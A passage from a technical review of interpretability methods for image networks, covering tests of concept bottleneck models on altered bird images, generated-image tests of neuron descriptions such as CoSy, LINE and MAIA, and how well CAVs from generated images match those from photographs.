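One of the six was a CEM, and it did much worse on SUB than the earlier CEM. It predicted the new attribute in 32.6 percent of the pictures and the old attribute in 47.7 percent, even though it was far more accurate on all of CUB's concepts (96 percent, compared with 81.3 percent for the earlier CEM). The earlier CEM's good result on SUB may therefore have more to do with its training than with its design.

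These experiments lack a control on unaltered birds. A CBM that reported a yellow crown in 40 percent of the altered blue jays but only 2 percent of normal ones would be unreliable, but it would not be ignoring the crown. In *What You See Is What You Certify*, Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues (2026) added such a control. They measured how often a model scored the new attribute above the species' typical one, both on SUB and on real photographs of the same species, which usually show the typical attribute.

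| Model | New attribute scores higher on SUB | Same attribute scores higher on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One network that sees the whole bird | 44.4% | 15.8% |
| Separate networks, each seeing one body region | 55.9% | 13.9% |
| Network that learns a typical pattern for each attribute | 60.1% | 31.6% |

The first network predicts concepts much as an ordinary CBM does. It chooses the swapped-in attribute less than half the time, but nearly three times as often as it makes the same choice on real photographs, so it doesn't just output the species' usual attributes. The third network scores highest on SUB, but the separate networks rank first when measured by their increase over real photographs. Generated birds without a swap would be a stricter control, because real photographs differ from SUB's pictures in other ways too.

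### Training models to look at the right part

To prevent guessing, each of the separate networks in this experiment receives only a crop of the head, wing, body, tail or leg. The head network can't infer the colour of the crown from the wings, but it can still infer it from the bill, which is in the same crop. This may be why the separate networks followed 71.9 percent of the swaps elsewhere on the body but only 33.2 percent of those on the head. When Ngo and colleagues divided the head into five smaller regions, the figure for the head rose to 42.0 percent, but the networks still followed only 1.7 percent of swaps in eye colour.

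Restricting a model to a small field of view doesn't ensure that it uses the correct body part if it can select any region of the photograph. Saralajew and colleagues built a CBM that computes each concept score from a single 33 by 33 pixel patch, which it can select from anywhere in the photograph. With species labels, the selected patch was near the correct part for 80 percent of head concepts but only 18 percent of body concepts. For concepts of the body, wings and tail, the model mostly used the head, which is a good indicator of the species. With labels for each photograph, the patch was near the correct part for 59 percent of head concepts and 46 percent of body concepts.

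Labels for each photograph also improved results on SUB. In the experiment by Ngo and colleagues, they raised the share of swaps that the whole-bird network followed from 44.4 to 52.3 percent, and the share that the separate networks followed from 55.9 to 62.8 percent. Similarly, the CBM in the first table stopped favouring the old attribute once it had such labels. The species vote therefore seems to be part of the problem, even though researchers adopted it to remove noise.

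Heidemann and colleagues proposed two other remedies. One was to train a separate network for each concept, but networks trained this way almost always predicted "absent" on SUB. The other was to give more weight in training to images that show only one of two correlated concepts. When the correlation between the torus and the icosphere was 0.94, this weighting raised accuracy on the icosphere from 71.9 to 80.6 percent. It can't help if no such images exist, and someone would have to generate them.

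Some newer designs tie concepts to locations within a single network. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) trains the model to base each concept on the regions most relevant to it, and *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026) assigns each concept to a fixed body part. Information spreads between positions in late layers, so the activations at the tail may still reflect the head.

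Ngo and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea on new combinations of parts from the FunnyBirds renderer. Their models named a species only when the reported parts matched exactly one species. When a separate network processed each cropped part, 0.4 percent of these answers were wrong. When a single network processed the whole picture and the model used only that network's late activations inside each part, 13.8 percent were wrong.

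Cropping worked much less well on photographs of traffic signs with new combinations of frame and symbol. One network that saw the whole sign was wrong in 99.8 percent of the cases where it gave an answer. Separate networks for the frame and the centre were still wrong in 67 percent, mostly because they misread the symbol.

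## Generating images from a description to test a unit

SUB uses altered bird images to test models whose outputs already have names. Most units in a network have no name, or only one proposed by a program such as CLIP-Dissect. Researchers can check a proposed name with a text-to-image model. If a unit detects coffee mugs, pictures generated from the words "coffee mug" should activate it more than other pictures. This test needs no masks or labelled photographs, and it works for any description the generator can draw.

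### CoSy

In *CoSy*, short for "concept synthesis", Kopf, Bommer and colleagues turned this idea into a standard procedure:

1. The text-to-image model SDXL generates 50 pictures of the concept. For networks that recognise objects, the prompt asks for a realistic close-up photo. For networks that recognise places, it just asks for a photo.
2. The tested network processes these pictures and a large set of control images, which are ordinary photographs of many different things. The program records the unit's average activation for each image.
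3. Two scores compare the activations on the generated pictures with those on the control images.

One score is the AUC, as in INVERT, but computed over pairs of a generated picture and a control image. The other is the mean activation difference (MAD):

MAD = (mean activation on generated pictures − mean activation on control images) / (standard deviation of the control activations)

Suppose a unit's activations on the control images average 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The MAD is 3 if they average 0.5 on the generated mugs and 6 if they average 0.8. The AUC could be close to 1 in both cases because it depends only on which image of each pair has the higher activation. The MAD also reflects how much higher the activation is, but a few extreme values can distort it.

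To check the procedure, Kopf and colleagues applied it to 50 output neurons in each of four classifiers, since the correct names of output neurons are known. The average AUC was 0.98 or 0.99 with the correct class name, depending on the classifier, and between 0.44 and 0.49 with a randomly chosen one. The MAD was between 6.5 and 13.1 for correct names and close to 0 for random ones. Generating new pictures from the same words hardly changed the result, with an average AUC of 0.998 over six classes and ten repetitions.

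These are easy cases because a random class is usually nothing like the right one. The experiment shows that the test can reject "submarine" for a coffee mug neuron, but not that it can reject "teacup".

### What a high score leaves open

As with INVERT, a unit can have a high AUC for one concept and still respond strongly to many others. Suppose a unit responds equally strongly to mugs and to 5 percent of the control images, none of which shows a mug. Its activation on a generated mug is higher than on the other 95 percent and on half of the 5 percent, so its AUC is 0.95 + 0.025 = 0.975. If the control images come from 1,000 equally common classes, the unit could respond to mugs and 50 unrelated classes and still score almost as high as a perfect mug detector.

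The same weakness favours descriptions that are too narrow. "Tennis ball" would get a high score for a unit that detects round objects, since tennis balls are round. Kopf and colleagues point out that "a round object" might be the more useful description, but their scores don't measure how broad a description should be. An easy way to check is to look at the control images that activate the unit most. If they show oranges and wheels, "tennis ball" is too narrow.

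Generated pictures can have the same problem as the orange basketballs. A generator asked for a coffee mug may well add steam and a wooden table, and a unit that responds to wooden tables would then be mistaken for a mug detector. To rule this out, the tester would have to generate mugs in unusual places and wooden tables with nothing on them.

Low scores are ambiguous too, because the description may be wrong or the generator may be unable to draw it.

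### Comparing labelling methods

Kopf and colleagues used their test to compare names from INVERT, CLIP-Dissect and MILAN, a captioning model trained on people's descriptions of image regions. They tested 50 random units in a late layer of each of six networks. Over the six networks, CLIP-Dissect had an average AUC of 0.89 and INVERT 0.88. MILAN averaged 0.56, not much better than random names.

The comparison slightly favours INVERT because INVERT chooses the name with the highest AUC. It may also be unfair to MILAN, whose descriptions include "white areas", "similar patterns" and "nothing". Nobody could generate a useful picture of "similar patterns", so the low score doesn't prove that the description is wrong, though it does suggest that the description is of little use to a reader.

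The scores also depend on the list of words a method can choose from. Zaigrajew and colleagues later repeated the comparison and noticed that the original experiment had added the class names of two large datasets to the methods' usual lists. Without these additions, INVERT's AUC on a ResNet-18 was 0.85 instead of 0.93, although the two experiments also tested different units.

All the methods did worse in early layers, especially on the MAD. Units there respond to simple patterns, but the methods often named complex things instead. These simple patterns are hard to describe in words and hard to generate on their own. For example, a picture of diagonal edges usually shows something that has them. The test itself may therefore be partly responsible for the decline in early layers.

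### Dropping descriptions that fail

Newer methods use generated pictures to choose the description as well as to score it. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, start by discarding units without a clear preference. They keep a unit only if the activation that marks its top 1 percent of images is much higher than its median activation, with a ratio of 10 in their main experiments. They then crop the most active regions from the unit's top 20 images, sort the crops into groups of similar ones, and have CLIP propose two concepts for each group. Finally, a generator draws each concept, and the program computes

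activation rate = (generated pictures with an activation above T) / (all generated pictures)

The threshold T is the value that only 1 percent of the images in the probing dataset exceed, so about 1 percent of unrelated photographs should exceed it.

For one unit in a ResNet-18, CLIP gave two candidate descriptions, "curly dense coat" and a phrase about small round beards, presumably because the top images showed dogs that had both. The activation rate was 98 percent for generated pictures of curly coats and 26 percent for generated pictures of beards. Generated images are useful here because the probing dataset alone couldn't have separated the two concepts if they always appeared together.

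In a late layer of a ResNet-50, the average rate was 86 percent, compared with 58 percent for CLIP-Dissect, the best of the other methods. The gap is partly an artefact, because Ji and colleagues drop every description whose rate is below the average and then average the rest. For example, rates of 90, 80, 40 and 30 percent average 60 percent, but dropping the last two raises the average to 85 percent. This step would raise any method's average, so their unfiltered result of 73 percent is the fairer number to compare with 58, although it still leaves out the units without a clear preference.

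The method's average rate was lower for a network trained on satellite images (75 percent) than for one trained on images of places (84 percent). The generated pictures had the wrong perspective and texture for satellite images. CLIP-Dissect's rate also fell, from 57 to 43 percent.

### Revising the description after each score

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model, Llama 3.1, to improve the description step by step. It starts with a scoreboard of ten class names for the unit, five with high scores and five chosen at random. In each round, Llama 3.1 generates a new concept from the scoreboard, SDXL generates five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on those pictures becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, Llama 3.1 also generates a summary of the three best concepts, and the program returns the concept with the highest score.

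One unit's scoreboard started with "pool table" and "dumbbell". The language model linked the unit to exercise and generated "weightlifting", which scored higher. The model's summary, "table-based exercise", scored lower. On average, the language model generated the winning concept for 25 percent of units, and the rest kept one of the original class names.

LINE's average AUC on the CoSy test was 0.95 across six networks with 100 units each, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.82 for INVERT. The test favors LINE, because LINE searches for words whose SDXL pictures activate the unit, and the test then checks whether SDXL pictures of those words activate it. When Zaigrajew and colleagues switched LINE to another generator, FLUX, and kept SDXL for the test, its scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods.

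The researchers also ran a test without generated pictures, partly because the AUC and the MAD fail some basic checks. SigLIP, a vision-language model similar to CLIP, rated how well each description fitted thousands of real photographs, and they correlated these ratings with the unit's activations. The table shows both results, averaged over the four convolutional networks. It leaves out the two transformers because a software error affected their results for Describe-and-Dissect, a method that captions a unit's most active image regions and has a language model summarise the captions.

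| Method | AUC on generated pictures | Correlation on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.056 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.89 | 0.032 |
| INVERT | 0.84 | 0.033 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.83 | 0.058 |

Describe-and-Dissect has the lowest AUC but does as well as LINE on real photographs. A higher score on generated pictures therefore doesn't guarantee a better description of how the unit responds to photographs in general. All the correlations are very low. This is partly expected, because most photographs have nothing to do with the concept and the unit's activations on them vary for other reasons. But they also suggest that a short description accounts for only a small part of a unit's behaviour, even when the AUC is close to 1.

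The search may also miss concepts when a unit responds to several unrelated things, because it looks for the strongest response and may pursue only one of them. A user can check the scoreboard to see whether quite different concepts scored well. The results also depend on the starting list. LINE failed to find "graduation attire" for one unit, probably because none of the class names it started with led toward that concept.

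Taparia, Sagar and Senanayake (2025), in *Explainable Concept Generation through Vision-Language Preference Learning*, adjust the image generator instead of just the words. Their program generates two groups of pictures from a keyword and computes a TCAV score for each. If neither score is high enough, it retrains the generator to produce pictures more like those in the higher-scoring group. This can turn up patterns that nobody would have thought to test. However, the final score doesn't test the keyword, because the program keeps changing the pictures until the score is high. Someone would have to look at the final pictures to see what concept they show, and then test that concept on new images.

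### An agent that plans its own experiments

A researcher who suspects that a unit responds to wooden tables instead of mugs can design a new experiment to find out. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, an attempt to automate this. MAIA gives GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, a set of tools that it uses by writing short programs. It can look up the 15 photographs that activate a unit most, generate pictures from its own prompts, and edit a picture by written instruction. It can also ask a second copy of GPT-4V what a group of pictures has in common. Because the second copy doesn't know the earlier results, it is less likely to see only what would confirm the current guess. The classifier-testing agent of Li and colleagues works in a similar way.

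Editing an image helps separate an object from the others that usually appear with it. In an example from MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, MAIA added a bow tie to a picture of a face, and the unit's response increased. Pictures generated from the words "bow tie" would probably also show suits and white collars, so they couldn't show whether the unit was responding to the tie or to the rest of the outfit.

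Nobody knows the correct description of an ordinary hidden unit, so Rott Shaham and colleagues also built artificial units. Each is a segmentation model that takes a written description of one or more concepts. Its activation is the probability that the image contains them, and its mask marks where they are. The researchers took the descriptions from people's annotations of real units to make the artificial ones realistic.

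The researchers scored three descriptions of each unit, one from MAIA, one from MILAN and one from a human expert who could use MAIA's tools:

1. GPT-4 reads each description and writes prompts for seven pictures that should activate the unit and seven neutral ones. The three descriptions together give 42 prompts.
2. Another copy of GPT-4 picks the seven prompts that best fit each description and the seven that fit it least.
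3. A generator draws the pictures, and the program measures the unit's activations. A good description should go with high activations on the pictures that fit and low activations on those that don't.

MAIA's descriptions did better than MILAN's and roughly as well as the experts', both on the artificial units and on real units from three networks. The prompts come from all three descriptions, so each description is also tested on images suggested by the other two. This makes the test less one-sided than CoSy, which generates images only from the description being scored. But if a unit also responds to something that none of the three descriptions mentions, the test will probably miss it.

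The artificial units are probably easier than real ones, since they respond to the described concepts and to little else. They inherit the segmentation model's mistakes, so a unit meant to detect stripes detects whatever that model labels as stripes. Rott Shaham and colleagues warn that MAIA sometimes tries to confirm its first guess or draws conclusions from very few pictures, and that it still needs human guidance.

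MAIA is also expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that describing 100 units cost about $65 for a ResNet-50 and $116 for a transformer, using GPT-4o, a newer and cheaper language model. These costs include repeating the process for the units that had no description after the first attempt, about 10 in the ResNet-50 and 20 in the transformer.

A network with few units is cheaper to describe. In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) build concept bottleneck models without concept labels. They start from thousands of unnamed features of a sparse autoencoder, keep only those that a classification task needs (145 on average over six image datasets), and use MAIA to name them. At the prices above, naming 145 features would cost between about $95 and $170. Stammer and colleagues call checking these names an open problem and recommend that a person review them, which is at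 least feasible for such a short list.

### Descriptions of neurons in monkeys

The procedure can also be applied to biological neurons. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) applied it to 438 neurons in V1, an early area of the macaque visual cortex, and 205 in V4, a later area. They ran the generated pictures through "digital twins" rather than showing them to the monkeys. These twins are neural networks trained on recordings from the monkeys to predict how each neuron responds to an image.

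For every neuron, the researchers ran 1.2 million photographs through the twin and took the 15 with the highest predicted responses. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a language model that accepts images, captioned these photographs in detail and then summarised the captions in a short description. An image generator drew new pictures from the description. A description rarely specifies a pattern's exact position and angle, so the program also rotated, resized and shifted each picture to find the version with the strongest predicted response.

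In each area, the best picture produced a stronger predicted response than 95 percent of photographs for 96 percent of neurons. Random photographs that the program rotated, resized and shifted in the same way did so for only 8 or 9 percent. This control is needed because trying many versions of any picture will eventually find one that works fairly well. The criterion is still lenient because one successful picture is enough, whereas CoSy compares the activations on all 50 pictures with those on the control images.

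Lad and colleagues also used the 15 photographs with the lowest predicted responses to describe what suppresses a neuron, but only for neurons active enough at rest for suppression to be visible. In V4, pictures generated from these descriptions pushed the responses of 98 percent of neurons below their responses to 95 percent of photographs, compared with 13 percent for random photographs. In V1, the figures were 57 and 24 percent. Describing both extremes gives more information about a unit than describing only the images that activate it most, and testers of artificial networks could easily describe the suppressing images too. The results still depend on the twins, and only an experiment with a live animal would show whether a twin wrongly predicts a neuron's response to generated pictures.

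### From a word back to a picture

In these tests, a generator outside the network decides what the concept looks like. Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, reverse the process by building the picture from the network's own activations. They studied Gemma 3, a vision-language model that processes words and images in the same layers. For the word "Jupiter", they compute a direction in one layer as

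v = a("Jupiter") − b

Here a("Jupiter") stands for the layer's activations at the word, and b is the average for 100 other words. Subtracting b removes what all words have in common.

The program then starts with a plain grey image and changes its pixels over 600 steps to make the image's activations in that layer point in the direction v. Changing each pixel freely would probably produce noise that affects only this particular network, so the program builds the image from patterns at many resolutions, and shifts it and adds random noise at every step. Finally, GPT-5, which played no part in making the image, labels it with one word. If the label is "Jupiter", the direction for the word must contain some information about what the planet looks like.

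Wybitul and colleagues tried more than 100 concepts in seven of Gemma's 34 layers. In layer 1, GPT-5 recognised about half of the animals and activities and 70 percent of the seasons. But the question named the category, as in "What season is in the image?", and with four seasons, guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. The result for animals is much stronger evidence, because there are many possible answers and animals were the only category that GPT-5 recognised reliably when the question didn't name the category.

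Some of the images showed no object, only written words that described the concept, so GPT-5 could read the answer. Such images show that the layer connects a typed word with a picture of the written word, which is surprising so early in the network, but they aren't evidence that the layer encodes what the thing looks like. The researchers did not count how often this happened.

GPT-5 recognised almost nothing in the images generated from layers 15 and 20. These layers may still encode the concepts, because the search for an image can fail for other reasons. In roughly the same layers, the direction for "apple" was closer to the activations for random noise than to those for photographs of apples, so a search that follows this direction has little chance of finding an apple. A second model, InternVL 3, showed no such drop for animals, the only category tested on it.

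The method would also work with a direction that doesn't come from a word, such as a CAV fitted to photographs. A tester could then see whether the CAV for "basketball" produces images of a ball or just of something orange. At present, however, many of the images that GPT-5 recognises would be hard for a person to make out.

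## Whether generated images can stand in for photographs

A generated image of a coffee mug can look real to a person but produce different activations in a network than a photograph of a mug does. A concept activation vector (CAV) fitted to generated mugs could therefore point in the wrong direction, and a unit that detects mugs well in photographs could score poorly on generated ones. Researchers can measure the difference for any concept they also have photographs of.

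Astolfi and colleagues did this for 41 concepts. They collected 3,860 real images, between 50 and 120 per concept, from search engines and from datasets of textures, materials and objects. They also generated 200 images per concept with each of three generators (Flux 1.1 Schnell, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1), using one fixed prompt template for objects and another for textures.

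The researchers then computed CAVs from the real and the generated images, using the difference of two means, in two late layers of four classifiers: VGG-16, ResNet-50, Inception-V3 and ConvNeXt. The average cosine similarity between the CAVs from real images and those from generated images was 0.54 for Flux and GPT-Image-1 and 0.59 for Stable Diffusion.

### What a cosine of 0.55 means

A cosine of 0.55 corresponds to an angle of 57 degrees. If r is the real CAV and u is some direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1, the generated CAV is

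g = 0.55 r + 0.84 u

The cosine similarity between g and the real CAV is 0.55, so the part of g perpendicular to the real CAV is longer than the part parallel to it. But 0.55 is more than ten times the typical value for two random directions in a layer with 512 channels, which is about 0.04.

However, beating random directions is too easy, because both CAVs point away from the same control images. Suppose the average activations for striped, dotted and control images form an equilateral triangle. The CAVs for "striped" and "dotted" are then 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5, even though they represent different patterns. In practice, the control average probably lies nearer the middle, which would lower this figure. Comparing the generated CAV for "striped" with the real CAVs for other concepts would give the actual figure.

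A tester also needs to know how high the cosine could be. Two separate sets of real images don't give identical CAVs either, because each set is a small sample. If v is the CAV that unlimited images would give (before scaling it to length 1), S is the total variance of the activations among images of the concept, and n is the number of images per set, the expected cosine is roughly

|v|² / (|v|² + S/n)

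If |v|² = 1 and S = 10, the cosine between two sets of 25 images would be about 0.71, and between two sets of 100 about 0.91. The right comparison for 0.55 is therefore the cosine between two independent sets of real images of the same size.

*Towards Synthetic Concept Activation Vectors via Generative Models* (Campi, De Santis and colleagues, 2025), an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, reports such cosines for a few concepts. Real images agreed with each other at 0.94 for honeycomb patterns, 0.93 for taxi signs and 0.89 for newspapers. If these values are typical, sampling noise can't explain a cosine as low as 0.55.

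But both sets in each pair came from the same collection. CAVs from different collections can disagree far more, as Ramaswamy and colleagues found with classifier weights. A CAV from a second collection of real striped images might not match the first much better than a CAV from generated images does, so we can't assume the real CAV in these comparisons is the one correct answer.

Part of the gap may also come from the control images. If the control images are photographs and the concept images are generated, the CAV will include whatever distinguishes generated images from photographs. Generating the control images too, from prompts that don't mention the concept, should remove most of this difference.

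### Less variety

Astolfi and colleagues also split each set of images into two halves and compared the halves' CAVs. At every sample size, the CAVs from the two generated halves were more similar than those from the two real halves. The formula above gives this result if generated images vary less than real ones. If S were 4 instead of 10, the CAVs from two sets of 25 images would have a cosine of 0.86 instead of 0.71.

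High agreement between generated sets is therefore not evidence of quality. Generating 2,000 pictures instead of 200 would make the CAV more stable, but would not correct its direction if it were wrong.

CLIP's image vectors show the same pattern. Real images of a concept had an average similarity of 0.74 to each other, while generated images had similarities of 0.86 to 0.91 to each other, depending on the generator. The similarity between real and generated images was 0.67 to 0.71, only slightly below the similarity among real images. By CLIP's measure, a typical generated image is therefore a fairly ordinary example of its concept, but the generated set lacks unusual examples.

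Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, used 13 image generators released between 2022 and 2025 to make pictures of 200 kinds of object, then trained classifiers on the pictures and tested them on photographs. When the prompt was just the class name, classifiers trained on pictures from newer generators tended to be less accurate, even though newer generators follow prompts more closely. Pictures from many of the poorly performing generators clustered near some of the photographs, leaving many others with no generated picture nearby. Newer generators also tend to put the object in the centre, in front of a plain or blurred background.

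When the prompts were detailed captions describing the objects and background of real photographs, the generated pictures covered more of the real variety and the classifiers did better. A tester who has no photographs to caption could instead ask a language model for varied scenes. Captions did little for textures, however. A classifier limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which has to rely on texture, still transferred poorly from generated pictures to photographs. This is a concern for testing early layers, where many units respond to fine patterns.

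### Where generation works and where it fails

The averages hide large differences between concepts. The table gives some of the cosines that Astolfi and colleagues measured between real and generated CAVs.

| Concept | Flux | GPT-Image-1 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guitarist | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Honeycombed | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Steeple | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Cloister | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
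| Chequered | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Pen | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Spotted | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Cast iron | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

Pictures of guitarists mostly look alike, as do pictures of steeples, and all three generators did well on both concepts. The low value for cloisters with GPT-Image-1 must be due to that generator's pictures, because the other two generators did very well when compared with the same real images. No generator was best on every concept, so a good average is a poor reason to trust a generator on a particular one.

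The fixed templates may explain some failures. Astolfi and colleagues classed cast iron as an object, so the template would have produced a prompt for a photo of "a cast iron shown clearly in action". A generator could produce a frying pan, a stove or a railing. Each would be a reasonable picture but might not match the real images in the comparison.

Campi and colleagues used older generators and removed faulty pictures with a model that compares images with text. Their cosines were higher, averaging about 0.69 over 34 concepts for Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022. The loss of variety in newer generators may be one reason, but the two experiments also differed in filtering and other details. Campi and colleagues conclude that generation works best for simple concepts such as textures, but their results are more mixed. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, "cloister" and "kitchen" both reached 0.89,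 while "striped" reached only 0.48.

*Towards Synthetic Concept Activation Vectors via Generative Models* also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a few real images of each concept. According to its supplement, this raised the cosine from 0.32 to 0.93 for "pen" and from 0.48 to 0.92 for "striped". It barely helped "cast iron", which went from 0.52 to 0.54, and it lowered "steeple" from 0.85 to 0.75. The average rose to about 0.78.

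Some of these gains may come from the generator learning the look of one collection, such as pens on white backgrounds, during fine-tuning. A comparison with photographs of pens from another source would show how much of the gain comes from depicting pens better. Anyone with a few real images could also fit a CAV to them directly, so fine-tuning is worthwhile only if it works better than that.

### Importance scores

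Most testers want a CAV to find out how much a concept matters to a class. Astolfi and colleagues measured this mainly with Visual-TCAV, a variant of TCAV that estimates the size of a concept's contribution as well as its sign. It calculates how much each channel contributes to the class score at each position, weights the channels by the CAV, and sums the results over the parts of the image where the concept appears.

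The scores from real and generated images differed by about 0.04 on average, with standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.06. That difference is large relative to the scores themselves, since most concepts scored below 0.13 even with real images. For Dalmatians, "spotted" scored 0.171 with real images and between 0.018 and 0.032 with generated ones. The scores for "steeple" in churches were much closer, at 0.111 with real images and 0.067 to 0.112 with generated ones.

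In most of the errors, generated images gave lower scores than real ones. Using several generators doesn't reliably expose this problem. For example, the importance of cast iron to waffle irons scored only 0.027 to 0.041 with all three generators, but 0.130 with real images.

Ordinary TCAV scores can also change greatly when generated images replace real ones. "Spotted" had a score of 0.94 for Dalmatians with real images and 0.92 with Flux, but 0.42 with GPT-Image-1 and 0.39 with Stable Diffusion. A tester who used either of the last two would have concluded that spots count slightly against Dalmatians. For "woven" and overskirts, real images and Stable Diffusion both gave 0.05, while Flux and GPT-Image-1 gave more than 0.6.

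### Removing the concept

In another experiment, Astolfi and colleagues used GPT-Image-1 to remove the concept from photographs of the class, for example the grass around a golf ball. They recomputed the importance scores on the edited photographs. If a CAV represents grass, its importance should fall when the grass is gone.

Editing out a concept lowered its importance score by 0.031 on average with CAVs from real images, but only by 0.013 to 0.016 with CAVs from generated ones. Astolfi and colleagues take this as further evidence that generated images miss part of the concept. However, judging by the results for individual concepts, the scores from generated CAVs were roughly half as high before the edit, so removal took away a similar share of the importance in both cases. The generated CAVs seem to underestimate importance in general, and the removal experiment adds little to that finding.

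To check the edits, the researchers used real concept images to measure how much each edit reduced the concept's importance, then compared this with the fall in the probability of the class. The rank correlation was 0.656, so edits that caused a larger fall in one usually caused a larger fall in the other. This is reassuring, but an edit that damages the whole object would also lower both. Some requests made such damage hard to avoid. For example, removing "sphere" from a photograph of a golf ball requires removing or deforming the ball. Edits of similar size that leave the concept intact would have been a useful control.

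### How single neurons respond

In *CoSy*, Kopf and colleagues tested whether individual neurons respond as strongly to generated pictures as to photographs. They used ten output neurons in each of four classifiers, with 50 generated pictures and 50 photographs per class. The neurons responded slightly more strongly to the generated pictures, but the two sets of activations overlapped heavily.

Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026), in *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, got a different result for hidden neurons. They studied the 64 neurons in the last hidden layer of networks that recognise kinds of scene, and named them by concept induction, the method of Dalal and colleagues. For each photograph, one generator produced a new image from the scene's name and a list of the objects in it. Another generated a new version of the photograph itself, guided by a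 similar prompt.

The fairest test compares a neuron's activation on a photograph and on its generated replacement, using only neurons whose concept appears in the photograph, such as a "toilet" neuron for a picture of a bathroom. If there is no systematic difference, the photograph should produce the higher activation about half the time.

| Network | Replacement for the photograph | Photograph gives the higher activation |
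|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | Stable Diffusion, from text | 66% |
| Inception-V3 | Stable Diffusion, from photograph and text | 74% |
| Inception-V3 | Same photograph, compressed | 48% |
| Inception-V3 | Same photograph, slightly blurred | 51% |
| Inception-V3 | Same photograph, more blurred | 57% |
| ResNet-50 | Stable Diffusion, from text | 72% |
| ResNet-50 | Stable Diffusion, from photograph and text | 54% |
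| ResNet-50 | FLUX, from text | 69% |
| ResNet-50 | FLUX, from photograph and text | 57% |

The compressed and blurred photographs show that a slight loss of quality isn't enough to explain the weaker responses. But the pictures drawn from text may lack some of the listed objects. Their prompt also specified an "interior", while neurons with names like "snowy mountain" and "skyscraper" suggest that some of the scenes were outdoors. The redrawn photographs mostly avoid these problems, and for ResNet-50 they produced responses much closer to those for the originals.

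Two of the more dramatic results provide little evidence about generated images. When Sen Sarma and colleagues looked only at neurons that fired strongly on the photograph, those neurons fired more strongly on the photograph than on its replacement up to 98 percent of the time. But a neuron picked for its unusually high activation on one image will usually be less active on any other, and even a slightly blurred copy of the photograph gave 75 percent. In another test, they counted how many of these neurons still fired strongly on the replacement. That number can't be higher than the original count, so any difference had to favour the photograph, as it also did when the replacement was a compressed copy.

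### Similar response, different direction

A neuron can respond equally to real and generated pictures even if the CAVs computed from them point in very different directions, because its activation depends on only one direction in the layer before it. Suppose a layer has three activations, which average 0 on the control images. They average (3, 3, 0) on photographs of mugs and (3, 0, 3) on generated mugs. An output neuron for "mug" that depends only on the first activation receives an average input of 3 in both cases. Yet the cosine between the two CAVs is 9/18, or 0.5, close to the average that Astolfi and colleagues measured.

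This is roughly what we would expect from training. The classifier has learned to give every kind of mug a high mug score, whatever the lighting, style or background, but its hidden layers can still carry information about all three. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found a similar asymmetry. Classifiers trained on photographs recognised generated pictures fairly well, but those trained on generated pictures did poorly on photographs. The generated pictures contain enough of the usual cues for recognition, but too few of the variations a new classifier would need to learn.

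The results for hidden neurons fit this too. In the ResNet-50 with pictures from FLUX, 34 of the 64 neurons were less active on average on pictures drawn from text, and 31 were less active on redrawn photographs. Because only about half the neurons became less active, the direction of the layer's activations changed more than their overall level. The shift was more one-sided in the Inception-V3, where 42 neurons were less active on pictures drawn from text and 53 on redrawn photographs.

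The type of picture probably matters as well. Kopf and colleagues asked for a close-up of a single object, which is about the easiest way to show a mug. A toilet or a car in a generated scene is smaller and appears among many other things.

### Cost and suitable uses

Generating the pictures took Astolfi and colleagues 5 to 10 minutes per concept on an ordinary graphics card with 10 gigabytes of memory, or about 12 hours in total for Flux and Stable Diffusion. GPT-Image-1 took 8 hours and cost about $150 for roughly 10,000 images at 1.5 cents each, including the edits for the removal experiment. Computing the activations, CAVs and importance scores took another 4 to 6 hours.

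Generated images are good for narrowing down a list of possible concepts or descriptions. If a unit responds strongly to generated mugs and weakly to other generated objects, "mug" is worth testing further. A weak response is less informative, especially for a hidden unit or a texture, because the unit might still respond to photographs of the same thing. Generated images are a poor basis for judging how important a concept is or for ranking two concepts with similar scores.

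A few dozen photographs are enough for a basic check. The tester trains a linear classifier on the network's activations for the generated images, then tests it on the activations for photographs with and without the concept. If the classifier can't separate the two groups of photographs, the tester shouldn't use the CAV from the generated images to explain how the network processes photographs.

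## Checking the tests themselves

A test can have a correct label for every image and still give a wrong answer about the network. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of a unit in an X-ray network that a test names "lung opacity" although it responds to markings specific to one hospital. Researchers look for such failures by corrupting the labels on purpose to see whether the score falls, and by trying the tests on networks for which they already know the correct answer.

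### Names that are too broad or too narrow

In the toy example of Oikarinen and colleagues, a unit fires only on pets. The share of active images that show the concept can't rule out a name that is too broad, such as "animal". The share of concept images that activate the unit is 1 for "dog" and "cat" as well as "pet", so it can't rule out a name that is too narrow.

Both scores are common. Researchers measure the first when they show people a unit's top images and ask whether a name fits. The activation rate that Ji and colleagues compute from generated pictures is an example of the second. (Oikarinen and colleagues call the first share recall and the second precision, because they treat the activations as the truth and the labels as a prediction. Researchers who treat the unit as a detector of the concept use the two names the other way round.)

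### Spoiling the labels

Oikarinen and colleagues turned these two errors into sanity checks. They start with a unit and its correct concept, then change the labels:

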